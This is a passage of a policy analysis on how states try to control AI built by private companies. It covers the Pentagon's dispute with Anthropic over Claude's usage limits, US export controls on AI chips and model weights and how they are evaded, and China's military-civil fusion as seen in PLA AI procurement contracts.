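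The two courts also emphasised different facts. The appeals court noted that limits built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin had examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Neither point refutes the other. A company with no access to a deployed model can still have trained it to refuse certain tasks, and those refusals remain when the military deploys it. But the Pentagon tests each model before using it, and Michael's memorandum didn't explain why those tests would miss such refusals.

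On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November. If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work on them, but those contractors can use it for unrelated business.

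### Whether a supplier can set the terms

Anthropic's position rests on an ordinary commercial principle. A supplier decides what it will sell and on what terms, and a customer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. The Pentagon's principle is that an army can't depend on a supplier able to restrict or alter a product it uses in combat. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, puts the second view for the America First Policy Institute. A company may criticise the government and decline its business, Thayer argues, but a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. (Thayer filed a brief supporting the government.)

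The Pentagon's best evidence concerns who would interpret the limits. Michael told the California court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. If so, officers might have had to wait for the company's decision during an operation. Anthropic's best reply is that "all lawful uses" leaves the government to interpret its own limits, in a field where the law has not kept up with the technology.

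The two principles conflict less than they seem to in this dispute. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to one. The Pentagon's principle is a good reason to stop buying Claude, and it may also justify keeping Claude out of contractors' military work, where a model can fail in the same way. But it doesn't justify forbidding a contractor to use Claude for unrelated civilian work.

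That wider ban makes more sense as leverage, because the Pentagon was such a small customer. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or an average of $25 million a quarter. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, nearly 700 times as much. With that much civilian business, Anthropic could refuse terms that a traditional defence contractor could hardly have refused. Hegseth's ban threatened some of that business, and Reuters reports that Anthropic puts the cost of the designation at billions of dollars in lost sales.

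### A request without a contract

The government has also influenced the labs without buying anything from them. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the labs to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them paused.

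Anthropic and OpenAI responded on 5 December with a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They reported these to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The statement announced no pause, but *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reported that the companies had restricted access to the research. They also plan to move their own systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027.

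This was a much easier request than the one about Claude's terms. The labs had raised the matter themselves, they depend on the same encryption as everyone else, and the NSA has rare expertise in breaking and protecting codes. Such cooperation may not be entirely voluntary, though. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models before release, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the Pentagon was relying on Anthropic to report dangerous discoveries while officially regarding the company as a supply-chain risk.

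### The price of control

Johansen and Kruck offer a theory of why the Pentagon keeps changing how it deals with such companies. A state wants private experts to be as capable as possible but also wants to control what they do. It can't maximise both, because tight control drives away the experts it needs or hampers their work. Each arrangement therefore disappoints someone and leads to another reform. Which of four modes of control the state chooses depends on how fast technology is changing and how strong the competition with rival states is.

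| | Moderate geopolitical competition | Strong geopolitical competition |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate technological change** | Collaborative capacity-building: state and companies pool their abilities (1990s) | Centralised capacity-building: the state develops its own (mid to late 2010s) |
| **Strong technological change** | Soft regulation: voluntary codes and flexible contracts (2000s to mid-2010s) | Hard regulation: binding rules, monitoring and penalties (early 2020s) |

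Johansen and Kruck test the theory on autonomous weapons in the United States, and it fits the history of the Pentagon's offices fairly well. DIUx belongs to the period of soft regulation, and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to the attempt at centralisation. The dating of technological change is less convincing. Johansen and Kruck rate change as moderate in the mid to late 2010s, partly because growth in patents stalled, and say that the computing power used for training doubled every 3.4 months in the early 2020s. But OpenAI published that rate in 2018, as an estimate for the largest training runs since 2012, and the transformer dates from 2017. If change was already strong then, the theory would predict hard regulation several years too early.

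For 2026, with fast technical change and intense rivalry with China, the theory predicts hard regulation. The dispute with Anthropic took that form, with a rule for every AI contract, a deadline and a severe penalty. Its content is less typical, because the company wanted limits on use and the state was removing them. It still counts as control, because the theory's definition covers reliable access to a technology as well as preventing its misuse. The cryptography request looks closer to soft regulation, though the government made it under the same conditions. Johansen and Kruck allow that modes can overlap, but the theory predicts less when they overlap more.

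The theory also implies that punishing Anthropic should have deprived the government of some expertise. The government's behaviour suggests it thought so. The Pentagon kept Claude for a transition period and went on negotiating after the designation. In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with strong hacking abilities, and according to news reports Lin cites, the NSA and NASA had begun to use it. But these exceptions also limited the loss, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break with Anthropic. No public test compares the Pentagon's work with and without Claude, so the size of any loss is unknown.

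It is also unclear whether the exclusion changed other labs' terms. Hegseth issued his rule on lawful use seven weeks before he excluded Anthropic, so a company that accepted the rule later may have been responding to the rule itself rather than to the exclusion. OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a leaked memo as "safety theater". Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, but their employers kept selling to the Pentagon in 2026. In 2018, staff protests had been enough to make Google end its part in Maven.

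## Whether states can restrict or direct AI built by companies

In 1990, Branscomb warned that the old limits on the spread of military technology were becoming unworkable. The main one was CoCom, a committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries until it closed in 1994. Branscomb blamed global business, because companies were becoming multinational and taking technology, capital and skilled people across borders with them. He expected every country's armed forces to depend on foreign technology, and thought Americans should even welcome this if the supplier was an ally.

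But dependence also gives the supplying country some power, and the United States now uses that power against China. Chinese AI companies have relied heavily on chips that American firms design and TSMC makes in Taiwan. Washington's efforts to keep such products from China, and Beijing's efforts to make its own companies serve its army, test how far a state can control technology it did not develop.

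### Why civilian origin makes control hard

Foreign sales help pay for the development of commercial technology. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, earned about $17 billion in revenue from China and spent $12.9 billion on research and development worldwide. A ban on sales to China leaves less money for developing new chips and gives Chinese chipmakers a market with less competition.

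A commercial product may also be in wide use before a government decides to restrict it. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, Meta's open-weight model, for intelligence work. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and Meta could not recall the copies.

Finally, the civilian and military versions barely differ. Hickey's point about the low cost of switching a model to military work applies even more to chips, which need no conversion. An export official can't tell from a shipment of processors whether the buyer will train a shopping assistant or a targeting system. This is one reason the American rules of October 2022 restricted advanced AI chips for all of China instead of only for its army.

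### Controls on chips

In 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control office of the US Commerce Department, began requiring a licence for chips that reached two thresholds. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations a second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second when exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both thresholds. It performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second (312 × 16 = 4,992), and its connections ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

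Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing performance but slower connections, and sold it in China. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the test of connection speed, which brought the A800 under export controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, a chip with much lower processing performance. The Trump administration restricted that too, in April 2025, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. That summer the administration agreed to allow H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 in return for 25%. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the measure of processing performance, and chips had once needed a licence at 4,800.

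The United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). But officials are under pressure to allow chip sales as well as restrict them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the department, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, citing three people with knowledge of the matter.

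The rules cover chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad is subject to American control if it was designed with American technology or software, or if the factory depends on equipment made with such technology. Almost every advanced chip meets that test.

But they did not stop a Chinese company from renting time on chips in another country. In November 2026 the bureau tried to close that gap. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes the new rule as a limit on chips for data centres in the more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes. ABC News reports that it covers data centres elsewhere that serve companies from such countries, and requires those data centres to identify their end users. ABC's account better fits the rule's stated aim of stopping companies "headquartered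 in countries of concern" from training advanced models on American chips. The rule also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

The case of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, shows why the bureau was worried about both rental and smuggling. Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities suspect it of illegally diverting Nvidia chips to China, though CyberScoop says only that some of the chips may have reached the country. Its deals with Nvidia reportedly came to $12 billion. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. In November 2026 the treasury secretary complained that Commerce had been late to restrict the company's supply, and Trump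 suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. House Democrats have since asked for records of the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

### Controls on model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the bureau issued a rule that would have expanded the chip controls and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The weights control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains, because requiring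 a licence for a file that is already public would be useless.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) extended its control to model weights that a foreign company produced on American chips, and to versions later modified by further training. Companies headquartered in a short list of allied countries could receive weights without a licence, but had to store them securely if they kept them outside those countries. Cloud providers that helped a company headquartered elsewhere train a controlled model were to ask whether it planned to export the model.

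None of this took effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce the requirements due to begin on 15 May, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The administration promised a replacement.

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, about 8,000 chips would take a year to reach the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations. The rule let many foreign buyers receive roughly 1,700 such chips a year without a licence, and the chips from one year's allowance would have taken almost five years to reach the threshold. In January 2025, the threshold therefore looked like a level that only a rich company could reach.

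On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. The figure covers all of training, including the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage, and in many cases the total was considerably lower, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If the weights rule had been in force, Anthropic would not have needed a licence under it to export most of its 2026 models. One reply to the post suggests that the strongest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations. If so, the rule would have covered those two but not others that were nearly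 as capable.

The bureau used the number of training operations as a proxy for what a model can do, but the proxy becomes less reliable each year as algorithms improve. The threshold was adjustable, but a lower one would also cover older models. At 10^25 operations, it would cover GPT-4, a model from 2023, if outside estimates of its training are right.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that labs set themselves limits on this loss and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A lab can't get around such a limit with a more efficient algorithm, because loss measures the result of training, not the resources used. But it doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning,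 which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. An export official would also have to rely on the company's own measurements.

### Do the controls work?

The case for chip controls is that AI's supply chain has a few bottlenecks. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. CoCom had no comparable bottlenecks to use in commercial electronics. Computing power is also still scarce. Kaplan gives evidence that models can be trained efficiently, but still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A country with few chips can use efficient algorithms to train a good model, but a country with many chips can use the same algorithms to do more and can run far more copies of the finished model.

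The case against the controls is that they cost American companies revenue and can be evaded in several ways. Chinese companies can smuggle the chips or rent them. They can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, to get some of the benefit of computing that an American lab has paid for. Distillation requires only access to the stronger model, which its developer sells to the public, so no chips or weights have to cross a border. A foreign army can also skip most of the training by starting with an open-weight model.

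On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that one American official saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

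Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Four years after the first chip rules, a Chinese company could publish a model nearly as good as any that an American customer could buy.

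By that measure, the controls have not kept China years behind, but they may still have had an effect. Without them, Chinese labs might be level or ahead. A longer lag wouldn't prove that the controls worked, either. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind, even though no export rule limits the chips Amazon can buy in the United States. Benchmarks also don't measure how many users or soldiers a country has the computing power to serve, which is where a chip shortage might matter most. Better evidence would be whether Chinese companies delayed, shrank or abandoned training runs for lack of chips, and whether those changes followed the dates of the rules.

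### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's state strategy for joining its civilian and military technology, industry and research. It grew out of an older policy that mostly promoted spin-off. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping began encouraging state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods, to help the economy and make the arms makers more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of his defence policy. Xi puts more weight on spin-on than Deng did. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) explains that he wants the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to draw on the whole civilian economy, and wants civilian firms to compete with the state-owned arms makers. American reformers of the 1990s had similar hopes for civil-military integration, and Chinese officials under Hu studied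 the American example.

In 2017 the Communist Party created a central commission for military-civil fusion, headed by Xi. State-owned groups such as China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) do much of the practical work. CETC has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries, and it adapts civilian technology for military electronics. Seven universities with close military ties, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, do applied research for the PLA. Beijing has used the term "military-civil fusion" less in public in recent years, but McFaul and colleagues see no change in its goals for the defence industry.

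The Chinese state influences companies more visibly through money than through orders. Subsidies and tax incentives encourage technology firms to adapt their products for the military, according to *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, published by The Decoder. Provincial governments also invest directly. Fujian and Guangxi, for example, invested heavily in Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016 by a former fighter aircraft designer. The company later sold the PLA a combat drone, one of the first known cases of a non-state-owned company supplying a complete weapon system.

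Beijing can also compel companies to help it. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and a 2010 law lets the state requisition civilian resources when it mobilises for defence. The US government has similar powers under the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic.

### What the contracts show

Procurement records are the best public evidence of how this works in AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) first examined 343 AI equipment contracts from more than 66,000 records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020.

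For the center's 2025 study, McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find the notices and extract the details, and checked a subset by hand. They counted a wide range of technology as AI-related, including language models, drones, logistics systems and virtual reality. Of the 3,789 organisations that appeared as bidders, 1,560 won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues then looked closely at the 338 that won at least two, and sorted them by how they described their ownership.

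| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts won | Disclosed value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

(The number of contracts for state-owned companies is an estimate from their total, their average and the share of notices that gave no value.)

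Companies not owned by the state won nearly half of these contracts but only about a quarter of the disclosed money. State-owned groups won the largest contracts, and CETC alone won 90. Among companies not owned by the state, only iFlytek Digital, which works on speech and translation, reached 20.

McFaul and colleagues also found that the three types of supplier won about the same share of their recorded bids, 61 to 63%, and took this as a sign of real competition. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each notice listed only the three best bids, so many losing bids are missing. The comparison also covers only organisations that won at least twice, which excludes every company that bid repeatedly and never won.

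The number of published contracts for May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20% (16% in the study), and their value rose by 12.5%. Contracts with a published value totaled only $535.5 million over two years, less than the combined $800 million ceiling of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These figures exclude classified contracts, which may be much larger.

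### Command or purchase

If military-civil fusion lets Beijing readily command commercial AI, a lead for Alibaba or DeepSeek would also be a lead for the PLA. China's laws and the range of military suppliers support the view that it does. Civilian universities with no well-known military ties won contracts with clear military uses. East China Normal University, which an Australian tracker of Chinese universities rated "low risk", won five, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles understand their surroundings. Most suppliers that aren't state-owned are not under American sanctions, so blacklisting the traditional arms makers would miss them.

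But the companies in the study aren't much like the labs that build frontier models. At least 208 of the 243 had less than $10 million in registered capital, the sum that shareholders commit to a company. Many specialise in drones, simulation or data analysis, and some, including Tengden, have roots in the state sector. Their contracts look more like purchases than commands. Companies bid because military work can pay better than civilian work, where competition is stronger, and because a public contract can lead to others that the PLA awards by invitation. McFaul and colleagues say that private firms still face high barriers, that state-owned companies remain shielded from competition for major weapons, and that a decade of reform has had mixed results. The researchers can't tell whether the newer suppliers came in because of fusion policy or simply because China's technology sector grew.

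The evidence suggests that Beijing can buy widely from small firms and has legal powers it could use, but it has not shown that it can direct its leading AI companies at will. For some purposes it may not need to, because the PLA can hire a contractor to install an open-weight model from DeepSeek or Moonshot without asking the developer for anything. An American contractor could also install the same model.

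More contract data could test the stronger claim. It would help to know which model each contract used, whether the model's developer or an outside contractor did the work, and how much of the money went to leading AI companies once invitation-only and classified awards were included. Repeat orders would show whether trials led to lasting use. Deployment data would be even more useful, because it would show how many units use a model, how long after civilians they got it, and whether the PLA gets versions that the public doesn't. It would also help to find a case in which a Chinese lab refused a military request and to learn how Beijing responded.
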